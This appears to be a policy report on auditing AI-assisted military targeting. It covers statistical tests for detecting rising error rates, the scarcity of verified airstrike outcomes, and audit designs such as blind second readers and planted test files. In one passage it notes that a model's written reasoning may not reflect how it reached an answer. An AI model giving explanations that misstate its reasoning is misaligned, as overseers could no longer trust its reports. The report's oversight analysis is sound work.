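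### How many outcomes a single test needs

The simplest test compares one new sample with a known error rate. The staff count the errors in the sample and raise an alarm if there are more than chance would plausibly produce at the old rate. The sample size they need is

n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where:

- n is the number of verified outcomes;
- p₀ is the usual error rate, here 0.05;
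- p₁ is the higher error rate the staff want to be able to detect;
- z_α depends on how often they will accept a false alarm, and is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise;
- z_β depends on how reliably they want to catch a real rise, and is 0.842 for an 80 percent chance, which statisticians call 80 percent power.

The square roots measure how much single outcomes vary by chance at each error rate. For a rise from 5 to 8 percent, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.271, or about 0.587. Dividing by 0.03 and squaring gives 383 outcomes. They would contain about 19 errors at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and the staff would raise the alarm at 27 errors.

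| Rise in the error rate | Verified outcomes needed | Decisions needed if staff verify one in ten | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 25% | 14 | 140 | 28 |
| 5% to 8% | 383 | 3,830 | 115 |
| 5% to 6% | about 3,120 | about 31,200 | about 312 |

The smaller the shift, the more extra errors accumulate before the test detects it. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of decisions that must be checked, but only halves the extra errors per decision. At 340 targets a day, the pace of the US campaign against Iran, it would take about three months to reach 31,200 decisions.

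These figures are minimums. The formula slightly underestimates the number of outcomes needed when samples are very small. For the largest shift, an exact calculation gives 16 outcomes instead of 14. The formula also treats the old error rate as known. If the staff have to estimate it from past cases, they need about 834 old outcomes and 834 new ones to detect a rise from 5 to 8 percent.

Errors also tend to come in groups, for example when one old satellite image misleads analysts about a whole street. If outcomes arrive in groups of ten and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the staff would need 1.9 times as many outcomes, or about 730 instead of 383.

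The staff must also decide what counts as one case. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives an example from visual inspection in which a model is wrong on 5 percent of images. If an item takes 30 images to inspect and the errors are independent, the model will make at least one mistake on 78.5 percent of items. A developer's error rate per image can therefore be much lower than the error rate per target.

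### Adding up the evidence case by case

A single test also requires the staff to choose when to run it. If they wait for 383 outcomes, they may discover a large shift much later than necessary, but repeating the test every few days increases the chance of a false alarm.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by updating a running total after every verified outcome. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Its rule is

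new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + w)

where w is the weight of the latest outcome. After an error, w is ln(p₁/p₀), and after a correct decision it is ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), with ln standing for the natural logarithm. The staff raise an alarm when the total reaches a level they have chosen in advance.

In a test for a rise in the error rate from 5 to 25 percent, for example, each error adds 1.61 to the total because an error is five times as likely at the higher rate, and each correct decision subtracts 0.24. Suppose the total is zero and the next eight outcomes are an error, two correct decisions, an error, a correct decision, an error, a correct decision and an error. After each outcome, the total is 1.61, 1.37, 1.14, 2.75, 2.51, 4.12, 3.88 and 5.49. With an alarm level of 5, the fourth error sets off the alarm.

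The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good decisions doesn't delay a later alarm. This helps detect gradual errors because a system may have worked well for months before it changes.

Dividing the alarm level by the average gain per case gives a rough estimate of the delay. At a true error rate of 25 percent, the total rises by about 0.225 per case, so it takes about 22 cases to reach the alarm level of 5. For a rise to 8 percent, an error adds 0.47 and a correct decision subtracts 0.032, so the average gain is 0.0081 and the estimated delay is about 620 cases. That estimate is somewhat too high because it ignores the floor at zero. A closer approximation gives about 520.

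A lower alarm level shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. Lowering it from 5 to 3 cuts the estimated delay for the smaller shift from roughly 620 cases to 370. But while nothing has changed, the staff will get a false alarm about once every 2,800 cases instead of once every 24,000. With 34 verified outcomes a day, that means one about every 12 weeks instead of one about every two years. The right level depends on what an alarm leads to. If an analyst only rereads some files, a few false alarms do little harm, but if each alarm stops a campaign, officers will soon start to ignore the alarms.

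For the same frequency of false alarms, the CUSUM chart is faster on average than repeating the single test on every new batch of 383 outcomes, even though the chart's figure of 620 is higher than 383. The repeated test would give a false alarm in one batch out of 20, or about once every 7,700 cases. It would also miss a shift to 8 percent in one batch out of five, and staff would have to wait for each batch to fill before they noticed anything.

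Both methods need a baseline that matches current conditions. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall but less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times later quoted. A cloudy month could therefore set off the alarm even if the software had not changed. The alarm would correctly indicate that errors had increased, but it would not identify the cause.

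### How accuracy can hide a shift

Staff can check thousands of decisions and still miss a shift if they record only overall accuracy. Suppose a test set has 500 targets and 500 other sites. At first, the staff and their software detect 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flag 10 percent of the other sites. Later they detect 95 percent and wrongly flag 18 percent. Accuracy falls only from 90 to 88.5 percent because the 25 additional detections offset most of the 40 additional false positives.

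If instead nine in ten sites in the test set were genuine targets, accuracy would rise from 90 to 93.7 percent, even though the staff would be almost twice as likely to flag a site that was not a target.

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, separates two reasons why such figures change. It assumes that each case produces evidence of some strength. Targets produce stronger evidence than non-targets on average, but the two groups overlap. Skill is the distance between the groups' averages. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which people or software classify a case as a target, so a lower criterion means they do so more readily.

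If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, two formulas give these values:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures skill, c is the criterion, H is the share of targets detected and F is the false positive rate. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. At first, z(H) is 1.28 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is 2.56 and c is zero. Later, z(H) is 1.64 and z(F) is −0.92, so d′ is still 2.56 but c is now −0.36.

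So the staff can still tell targets from other sites as well as before, but they are more willing to call a site a target. The table compares this shift with a loss of skill.

| | At first | Greater readiness | Less skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 90% | 95% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 18% | 16% |
| Accuracy on the evenly mixed set | 90% | 88.5% | 84% |
| Wrong sites as a share of those approved | 10% | 16% | 16% |
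| Skill (d′) | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.99 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |

More training in reading images might restore lost skill, but would do little about a lower criterion. Someone can lower the criterion openly by changing the software's threshold, as an officer described in the case of Lavender. It can also fall without any such decision, for instance if commanders praise long target lists. A lower criterion is a gradual error when nobody chose it, but a commander under attack may rightly choose to accept more false positives.

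Recording the two rates separately also reduces the number of cases needed. By the same formula, the staff would need about 2,580 verified outcomes to notice the fall in accuracy, but only 105 verified sites that were not targets to notice the rise in false positives. An evenly mixed set of about 210 cases would include that many.

These calculations assume that evidence about genuine targets and evidence about other sites follow bell curves of equal spread. If evidence about genuine targets varies more, d′ can change even when only the criterion has moved. The two rates remain valid whatever the shape of the curves.

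### Why verified outcomes are scarce and skewed

To calculate both rates, the staff have to know the truth about the sites they rejected as well as those they approved. They rarely do, because nobody strikes a site after an officer rejects its nomination, and usually nobody checks later whether the officer was right.

If the staff had verified outcomes only from approved sites, they could not distinguish greater readiness from less skill, because 16 percent of approved sites are wrong in both cases, as the table above shows. The number of approvals would be a clue, since it rises from 500 to 565 with greater readiness and stays at 500 with less skill. But it would also rise if the enemy opened more arms stores.

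Even approved strikes are seldom checked against independent evidence. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), a study by McNerney, Tarini and colleagues that Congress required, found that the military assesses civilian harm mainly from its own operational records, intelligence reports and overhead images, with information from ground forces where it has any. Video from the air can't show bodies under a collapsed roof, and in Afghanistan in 2010, assessments based on it missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them.

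*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), a New York Times investigation, examines the strike on Basim Razzo's home in Mosul on 20 September 2015. Intelligence had identified two neighbouring houses as a command centre of the Islamic State group (ISIS), possibly because they were confused with a former military compound nearby. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. Analysts saw no weapons and nothing overtly suspicious, but they treated men opening a gate as consistent with a headquarters.

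The strike killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The US-led coalition posted a video of it, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. Anyone checking the strike against its target file would have counted it as a success, since the bombs hit exactly the buildings the staff had chosen. In an internal assessment that October, the coalition found the report of civilian deaths credible, but it left the case out of its public count for more than a year because of what it called an administrative oversight. Investigators later declared the targeting process sound, although they could not review the drone footage because it no longer existed.

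The verified outcomes are also a biased sample. McNerney and colleagues cite a review by the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's senior planning body, of 191 incidents that the military accepted as credible. Military sources had identified 168 of them, but outside sources accounted for 58 percent of all the civilian casualties identified from 2015 to 2017. The military was good at noticing when a strike hit a few people in the open or in vehicles, but worse at noticing deaths inside buildings, where many more people tend to die.

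Strikes on wrong targets are especially likely to be missing from records of errors. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, analysed 1,311 Pentagon assessments from Iraq and Syria, of which the military had judged 216 credible. In the military's records, misidentification played a part in 4 percent of cases. At the sites reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of deaths and injuries. The visited sites were not a random sample, so 17 percent cannot be taken as the rate for the whole war, but the difference would be expected if assessors usually began with the intelligence that had misled the targeting staff. Khan also found that the command that approved a strike often examined it too, and that officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

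New evidence can overturn the original judgement. In November 2016, for example, US forces struck what they believed was an explosives factory near Raqqa, Syria. Analysts who later reviewed six months of images concluded that it was more likely a cotton gin.

Poor verification greatly increases the number of cases needed to reveal a shift. Suppose that assessors find only one in ten of the wrong targets, roughly the share of cases in which air video revealed civilian casualties in Afghanistan. A rise in the true error rate from 5 to 8 percent would look like a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 percent, and the staff would need about 4,050 assessed strikes, instead of 383, to notice it. If troops then captured the area and assessors began to find more of the old mistakes, the recorded rate would rise even if decisions had not got worse.

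Subtle mistakes in planning are also hard to verify. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on an Air Force experiment in which AI tools proposed courses of action with errors such as not accounting for which sensor suited the weather. Only a checker who knew the sensors well would recognise such an error.

Weighting can correct part of the skew. Suppose a staff has ordered 200 strikes near the front and 800 far behind it. Troops can reach the sites near the front more easily, so the staff verify 80 of those strikes and find four errors, but verify only 40 of the others and find six. The raw error rate is 10 out of 120, or 8.3 percent. But the rate among checked strikes is 5 percent near the front and 15 percent far behind it, so weighting each rate by the number of strikes ordered gives a best estimate of 13 percent for all 1,000. This works only if the staff choose cases more or less at random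 within each group. If they never verify strikes far from the front, no weighting can reveal the error rate there. When staff verify one decision in ten, multiplying the required sample by ten is therefore correct only if that tenth is representative.

### A ground survey in Iraq

Khan and Gopal investigated airstrikes on the ground, which the coalition seldom did. They visited all 103 strike sites they could identify from the period of ISIS control in three parts of northern Iraq: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of Mosul. At each site they interviewed witnesses, looked for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite images and checked allegations with local officials, security forces or health workers.

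They concluded that one in five coalition strikes had killed civilians. According to the coalition's figures, 89 of more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or one in 157. One in five is 31 times that rate.

The Iraqi air force had also bombed these areas, so Khan and Gopal asked the coalition to compare the sites with its strike log. Air Force analysts classed 30 sites as probable coalition strikes because the log recorded a strike within 50 metres. Six of those 30 strikes had killed at least 21 civilians. Extending the limit to 600 metres raised the number of matches to 65, of which 15 had killed at least 54 civilians. The 600-metre limit probably includes some Iraqi strikes, but the 50-metre limit almost certainly leaves out some coalition strikes. In the log, for example, the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, although the coalition had published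 a video of a direct hit on the plant.

Thirty is a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for six out of 30 runs from about 8 to 39 percent. Even 8 percent would be 12 times the official rate. The gap was so large that the coalition could have found it by visiting very few sites, but it lacked verification on the ground. If the official rate had been correct, eight randomly chosen sites would have had only a 5 percent chance of including even one deadly strike. At the rate Khan and Gopal found, the chance would have been 83 percent.

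The survey has some weaknesses. The three areas were built up and heavily bombed, while the official figure covers all of Iraq, including strikes on fighters in open country. The reporters may also have missed strikes that left little wreckage. But they left out western Mosul, where civilian deaths may have been highest. Comparing figures for Qaiyara alone avoids the difference in geography. The coalition acknowledged one civilian death there and the Iraqi air force none, whereas Khan and Gopal counted 43 deaths from 13 of 40 strikes.

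A civilian death also does not prove that the staff chose the wrong target. In about a third of the deadly strikes, civilians seem to have died because they were near ISIS fighters or facilities. In about half of the deadly strikes, the reporters found no discernible ISIS target nearby. This suggests perhaps one strike in ten hit a place with no military target, though an informant's report may have been correct when he sent it. In one such case, an informant had reported a mortar near a rail yard, but fighters moved it before the strike.

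The coalition had not responded publicly three weeks after publication, according to Airwars (2017). Its later figures still showed a far lower death rate than the survey. By the end of November 2017, CJTF-OIR (2022), the coalition's headquarters, had counted 28,562 strikes in Iraq and Syria and at least 817 civilian deaths, or about three deaths per 100 strikes. The 30 probable coalition strikes in the survey had killed civilians at a rate of at least 70 per 100 strikes. In the update that gave its totals, the coalition also reported that it had assessed 101 allegations and judged 92 of them not credible.

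This measurement error lasted for years. Humans produced most of the intelligence and made most of the decisions, so the survey doesn't measure the error rate of current targeting software. But a staff that used the official count as a baseline for new software would have started with a figure that was far too low.

### Monitoring a model without verified outcomes

A model's confidence is available immediately for every case, but it is a reliable substitute for verified outcomes only while the model is well calibrated, and calibration can fail when conditions change. A well-calibrated model is right in 90 percent of the cases to which it gives 90 percent confidence, so its average confidence equals its accuracy.

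In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an Air Force test of an experimental targeting program, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) carried the story that month. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that engineers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

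Checking three images would probably have been enough to expose this. If the program had been right 90 percent of the time, the chance of two or more errors in three images would have been under 3 percent. At its actual accuracy, the chance was 84 percent. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had performed this badly in real conditions, but the original report describes a test. The result is also old and comes from one experimental program, so it does not show how well current models are calibrated.

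Stadelmann and colleagues list several newer ways to estimate when a model is unreliable, including better calibration, methods that identify unfamiliar inputs, and ensembles, which combine several models. They caution that many existing systems lack these methods, which often need extra computing power and expertise, and that a model can still be wrong when its reported confidence is high. Without verified outcomes, a staff can monitor three things besides confidence.

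Software can compare new input data with the data the model learned from. In the Air Force test, this should have produced a warning, because the viewing angle had changed completely. A slow change is harder to notice. Stadelmann and colleagues use the term "quiet failure" for cases where a system built to flag sharp deviations ignores a gradual shift that an experienced analyst might find worrying. If night-time truck traffic grows by 1 percent a week, for example, no week looks unusual beside the previous one, but after a year the traffic is 68 percent higher. The staff should therefore also compare new data with a fixed period in the past.

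The staff can count how often the software flags a site. By the formula for a single test, they would need about 1,140 files to detect a rise from 200 to 230 flags per 1,000 warehouses. They could use every file without verifying any. As with the number of approvals, a rise would not identify the cause, and the count would stay the same if the software flagged wrong sites in place of an equal number of right ones.

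The staff can run a second model on the same cases and track how often the two disagree. If each model gives a yes-or-no answer, each is wrong 5 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 9.5 percent of cases. If one model's error rate rises to 8 percent, they will disagree on 12.2 percent, and the staff could detect that change with about 790 unverified cases. They would need 3,830 decisions if they instead verified one in ten. But models that learned from similar data often share errors, and if both acquire the same new error, their rate of disagreement may not change.

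None of these methods can detect a change in what the same evidence means. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine software that gives a site a high confidence score because it resembles past sites of hostile activity, although the same pattern now comes from a civilian supply operation. The inputs look like earlier ones, the confidence score is as high as before, and a second model trained on the same history would probably produce the same result. Only someone who knows what is happening at the site can discover the mistake.

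These methods are therefore most useful for deciding which cases to verify first. If a staff can check 34 cases a day, they might use 20 checks on unfamiliar inputs and cases where two models disagree, and choose the other 14 at random from approved and rejected nominations alike. The first group should contain more errors, but only the random checks can be used by themselves to estimate the overall error rate. At 14 a day, it would take almost four weeks to collect 383 of them.

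## Auditing decisions made jointly by people and machines

A random sample of verified decisions can show that a staff's error rate has risen, but not whether the software or the people got worse. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, but if analysts have stopped checking its advice, a better model only reduces errors until it develops a fault of its own.

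### Two causes with the same result

Wrong advice leads to a wrong decision only when someone accepts it, so

share of decisions spoiled by wrong advice = m × a

where m is the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, and a is the share of those wrong recommendations that people accept.

Suppose software recommends 1,000 sites for attack, 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, and the staff accept half of the wrong ones. They will approve 25 wrong sites, or 2.5 percent of all the sites recommended. A year later, the figure is 4 percent. The software may have got worse, so that 8 percent of its recommendations are wrong and the staff still accept half of those. Or the software may be as good as before, while the staff have become less critical and accept 80 percent of its mistakes.

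| Per 1,000 recommendations | At first | Software gets worse | Staff become less critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 95 | 80 | 110 |
| All rejections (overrides) | 120 | 120 | 120 |

A supervisor who counted wrong strikes would see a rise from 25 to 40 in both cases. Counting overrides would not help here, because the total also includes rejections of correct advice. In the last column, the staff still reject 12 percent of recommendations, perhaps because their commander expects some rejections, but they choose almost at random. They catch ten of the 50 wrong sites, and random choice at the same rate would catch six.

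The number of overrides won't always stay level like this. It would fall if the staff approved more of everything, but also if the software improved and gave them less to reject, so a commander could easily mistake careless approval for better software.

Both causes can also operate at once. If m rises from 5 to 6.4 percent and a from 50 to 62.5 percent, the result is again 4 percent. The software alone would have caused 0.7 of the 1.5 percentage point increase, and the staff alone about 0.6. The remaining 0.2 or so arises only because both changed, and no calculation can assign it to one of them.

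A rise in the acceptance of wrong advice isn't always the staff's fault. Suppose the staff accept 25 of 50 mistakes, and then an update adds 30 new ones that look exactly like good files, of which they accept 27. They still catch the old kind of mistake as often as before, but their overall acceptance of wrong advice rises from 50 to 65 percent (52 out of 80).

Testing people and software separately doesn't show how well they decide together. In early testing, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Analysts who always deferred to Maven would score 60 percent, while those who consulted it only when unsure might score above 84. An auditor therefore needs to know what people would have decided without the software's advice, or how they respond to advice that is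 known to be wrong.

### Recording a judgement before the advice appears

In the simplest design, the analyst studies the evidence and records a decision before seeing the software's recommendation, then makes a final decision. The system stores both decisions.

The first column of the table covers 50 wrong recommendations. Suppose the analysts had approved ten of those sites and rejected the other 40 before they saw the software's advice. If they then changed 15 of the rejections to approvals, they made 25 wrong approvals in total, but the advice caused only 15 of them.

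A year later the analysts approve 40 of 50. If they had again approved ten beforehand, they gave way on 30 of the other 40, twice the earlier rate of 15 out of 40. If they had instead approved 34 beforehand, they gave way on six of the other 16, which is the same as the earlier rate. In that case deference has not changed, and either the evidence has become more misleading or the analysts have learned the software's mistake.

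Even without verified outcomes, an auditor can count how often analysts defer to the software when they disagree with it. A rise would show that the software now has more influence, though it would not prove that the analysts are wrong to defer.

In the aircraft-identification surveys, which used this design, the West Point cadets followed about 8 percent of the wrong advice in the easy rounds, compared with 65 percent for the students who had the cockpit aid's advice from the start. The people and tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to when they received the advice.

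The main drawback is time, since the analyst has to assess the evidence without the software's help. Analysts who know that advice is coming may also enter a careless first answer. A staff could limit both problems by applying the procedure to one case in 20, chosen at random and without notice.

The design has two limitations. It covers only the files that reach an analyst, so it can't show how people would have judged a site that the software ranked 4,000th. The first judgement may also slowly stop being independent, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. If analysts had used the same software for a year, their first answers might already contain its errors, and the comparison would understate the software's influence.

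### Deciding old cases without advice

An auditor can avoid interfering with current operations by using closed cases. She draws a random sample from the archive, removes the original decision and any sign of the outcome, and gives the files to analysts who did not handle them. Only a randomly chosen half of the files include the software's advice. The analysts have the same time limit with or without it.

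If the analysts approve 23 percent of warehouses with the advice and 20 percent without it, the software is adding about three approvals per 100 files. Confirming a difference this small would take roughly 2,300 files in each group, or fewer if one analyst decided each file with the advice and another decided it without. This comparison measures the software's influence, but judging whether that influence is good requires verified outcomes.

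Archived cases are especially useful for finding the cause of a change in errors because they let the auditor change one factor at a time. To test the analysts, she gives today's staff last year's files with the wrong advice the software gave then. If they accept 80 percent of it and last year's analysts accepted half, theyearly change is in how the staff respond to advice. To test the software, she runs last year's files through the current version. If it gets 8 percent of them wrong instead of 5 percent, the software has changed. If both tests give last year's results, current cases have probably become harder, for example because the enemy has changed its habits.

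The weakness is that analysts may have learned the software's errors, as Vicente and Matute's volunteers did, so some of the readers should be people who have never used it. Such people will become harder to find as armies adopt the software more widely.

An archive also contains only what someone chose to collect. If the software determined where the drones flew, someone who reviews the archive without seeing the software's advice is still relying on evidence that the software selected.

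### A second reader who has not seen the advice

Breast-screening programmes in several European countries have two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles any disagreement. A targeting staff could do the same with a sample of current files. The second reader would see the raw evidence, but not the software's score, its ranking or the first reader's decision.

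This design can separate the two causes without any verified outcomes. If the second reader is right in 90 percent of cases, regardless of what the software and the first reader decide, the figures in the first table imply the following rates.

| Share of cases in which the second reader disagrees | At first | Software gets worse | Staff become less critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the software | 14.0% | 16.4% | 14.0% |
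| With the first reader | 19.6% | 19.6% | 22.0% |

If the software gets worse, the second reader disagrees with it more often. If the first readers become less critical, she disagrees with them more often, while her disagreement with the software stays the same. These increases in disagreement are small, so it would take about 1,350 double readings to detect the change in the software and 1,740 to detect the change in the first readers. At 34 double readings a day, one tenth of the pace of the campaign against Iran, that would take about 40 days for the software and 51 for the first readers.

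The calculation depends heavily on the second reader's independence. Skitka and colleagues' two-person crews were no better than individuals at catching the automated aid's mistakes, but both members of each crew could see the aid. Hiding the score from the second reader does not guarantee independence. A second reader at Minab who received the same database entry and old image would probably have confirmed the target. She would have needed a recent image, chosen by someone who had not seen the entry.

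Staff would also have to keep the two readers from conferring until both had recorded an answer. The second reader's accuracy can change too. If she starts to tire, she will disagree more often with both the software and the first reader, which looks different from either pattern in the table.

### Planted cases with known answers

Airport security services test baggage screeners by adding pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. The screener has to flag the weapon, and the machine then shows that it was a test. Supervisors can measure each screener's detection rate without waiting for a real bomb.

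The cockpit experiment worked in much the same way. The researchers made the aid fail on 12 of the 100 events, which let them measure how often students missed its mistakes. Accuracy over all 100 events showed only that the aid was helpful.

In targeting, an auditor would plant files that recommend striking sites she knows to be civilian, with realistic scores and evidence. The share of these files that staff approve is a direct measure of *a*, the rate at which they accept wrong recommendations. Because she knows the right answers, she needs fewer than 20 planted files to detect a rise in *a* from 50 to 80 percent. She would need hundreds of verified outcomes to detect the resulting rise in wrong strikes, from 2.5 to 4 percent.

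Testing a military staff with a planted target file is more dangerous than testing an airport screener with a harmless bag, because a staff that fails has approved an attack on civilians. The file must never reach anyone who can act on it. Software could recognize its identification number and block it before the weapons stage, but that software could fail. False coordinates are another possible safeguard, but they might reveal the test. It would be much safer to plant files in training or in a copy of the system that has no connection to weapons, although people may behave differently there.

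Planting wrong sites in the queue can also change the detection rate that the audit is meant to measure. In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Planting makes wrong sites less rare, so staff may also catch more of the ones that were not planted. That would help the operation, but the audit would then overstate how well units without planted cases catch errors.

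Planted cases cover only the mistakes that someone anticipated, which often leaves out gradual errors. Real mistakes with the names and places changed, such as an old entry that lists a school as the base it used to be, would make better test cases than invented ones.

### Would audits slow operations or make them unsafe?

Even at 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, there may be time for a second reading of every file. According to an article in War on the Rocks, that rate leaves about 86 seconds per targeting decision, but this is the average gap between decisions, not the time available for each one. Ten people working in parallel would each have more than 14 minutes per decision. Planners can also prepare many first-day targets long before a war.

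Audits also need only a sample of files. If a review takes five minutes, 340 files a day require about 28 hours of work, and a second reading of one file in ten adds less than three hours. Archived cases draw only on analysts' time from the live process, and staff can decide them in a quiet month.

The safety objection is stronger in some settings than in others. Withholding advice from a Patriot crew with one minute to react to an incoming missile could get people killed, so air defence crews should face such tests only in simulators. A short delay is rarely dangerous for a fixed target, such as a warehouse. With a second reading, the officer who decides still gets the advice, and only the second reader works without it.

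The War on the Rocks article argues that militaries can't keep their present form of review at such speed and should redesign it, partly with AI. It suggests a second AI system that constantly challenges the first one's recommendations. This could help catch mistakes the two systems don't share. But it would not measure whether people had become less critical, and they might become even less critical if they assumed the second system had done the checking.

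Auditing still slows operations a little, because analysts are scarce in wartime and reading files for an audit leaves them less time to read files for the next day's strikes. In return, the commander learns whether the error rate he relies on is still accurate.

### What the record must hold

None of these designs works if the staff can't reconstruct the original decision. For each recommendation, including those the staff rejected, the record should contain:

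- **Data version and age.** The auditor needs the exact entries and images that the software and staff used, with the date of each.
- **Model version.** A rise in errors that starts on the day of an update has an obvious suspect. If the system calls on an outside language model, the record has to identify that model too.
- **Threshold.** Without it, nobody can tell whether a longer target list reflects more enemies or a lower standard.
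- **What the screen showed.** This includes the order of the list, any warnings, and which images the analyst opened, since later testimony can be sincerely wrong.
- **Time spent.** A median of 20 seconds per file is a warning in itself. A long time proves less, because the analyst may have left the file open while doing something else.
- **Changes made.** The record should preserve the software's original advice, every edit, and the final decision, with the name of the person who made each change.

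The auditor can test whether a record is complete by replaying a few cases. With the stored data, model and threshold, the software should reproduce the original score. If it doesn't, something is missing. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so the staff also have to store the answer.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend keeping the readable reasoning that some models produce before answering. It can reveal, for example, that a model treated a rumour as a confirmed report. But this written reasoning does not always reflect what determined the answer, and in their memo they sensibly ask suppliers to declare the limits of such explanations. An auditor should treat the reasoning as a lead to check, not as proof of how the model reached its answer.

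Storage is a minor obstacle. Even at 50 megabytes per decision, 340 decisions a day would take up only 17 gigabytes. Drone video needs far more space, but investigators of the strike on Basim Razzo's home had to work without it.

Federal agencies may already be expected to keep some of these records. The US National Archives says they should keep records of AI use and results when they rely on them in decision-making, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. That would seem to include a target recommendation that an officer relied on. But records are much more useful if an auditor can find them by searching for a strike.

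### The Pentagon's answer about a strike in Iraq

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision to find possible threats. One of the strikes that night hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

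Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a Central Command spokesperson said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and also that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

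The answers could both be true if the investigators never checked whether AI was used, though Airwars treats them as apparently contradictory. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology behind the choice of target. If this investigation was similar, the lack of any indication that AI was used is very weak evidence that it was not.

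The second answer is also narrower than some summaries suggest. The spokesperson was asked to match one strike to an official's general remark, and might not have had access to records held elsewhere in the military. No published evidence shows that AI contributed to al-Rawi's death. Software could have identified the car correctly while the staff failed to notice a man nearby.

Still, two years after the strike, a command that had investigated it could not say whether software had helped choose the target. Without that information, analysts cannot make even the most basic comparison, between the error rates of strikes with and without AI. The attribution formula would be useless here, because nobody could say which recommendations to count.

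The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, has since taken a small step towards a remedy. Its director said in 2025 that it had created a standard notice for intelligence products made with AI. The notice will help an auditor only if it stays attached when an analyst copies the material into a target file. Reformatting can easily hide a machine's part in the work, as the report on the Chinese ship shows.

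### What the Pentagon's rules require now

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. It covers weapons that select and engage targets with some autonomy, but not software that recommends targets to a person.

On 19 May 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite it, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. No new version seems to have appeared by the end of November.

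A new version might not close the gap. Michael's examples were mine-hunting drones and missile interceptors, not software that ranks targets. The administration has also been loosening its AI rules. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring of systems in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review of the subject, told NPR that it was only a memo, not a binding instruction. KJZZ reports that four of the ten project officials GAO surveyed said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the shortage, but the review says it is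 unlikely to fill the vacancies.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which is already in force, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and some of its first deadlines have passed, according to LawAI. Such a framework could give auditors a dependable figure for m on a fixed set of cases, but it would not by itself measure how staff respond to the advice.

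### The decline of civilian-harm reviews

Audits also need verified outcomes, but the Pentagon offices that might supply them have shrunk. In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that a project to build a data platform for civilian harm had ended during a "realignment of priorities and resources". The platform could have linked reports of harm to particular strikes.

That same May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran. He also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept found that Central Command had nothing to add by July. By then, Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents involving civilian casualties. Its records depend largely on reports from the ground and don't show how military staff chose each target, but an auditor could use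 them to decide which strike files to open first.

Just Security notes that the Pentagon's framework for preventing and responding to civilian harm remains intact on paper, although its resources have fallen drastically since early 2025. In October, Central Command hosted a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies, but this does not replace the staff lost when the team of ten shrank to one.

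### What researchers and witnesses propose

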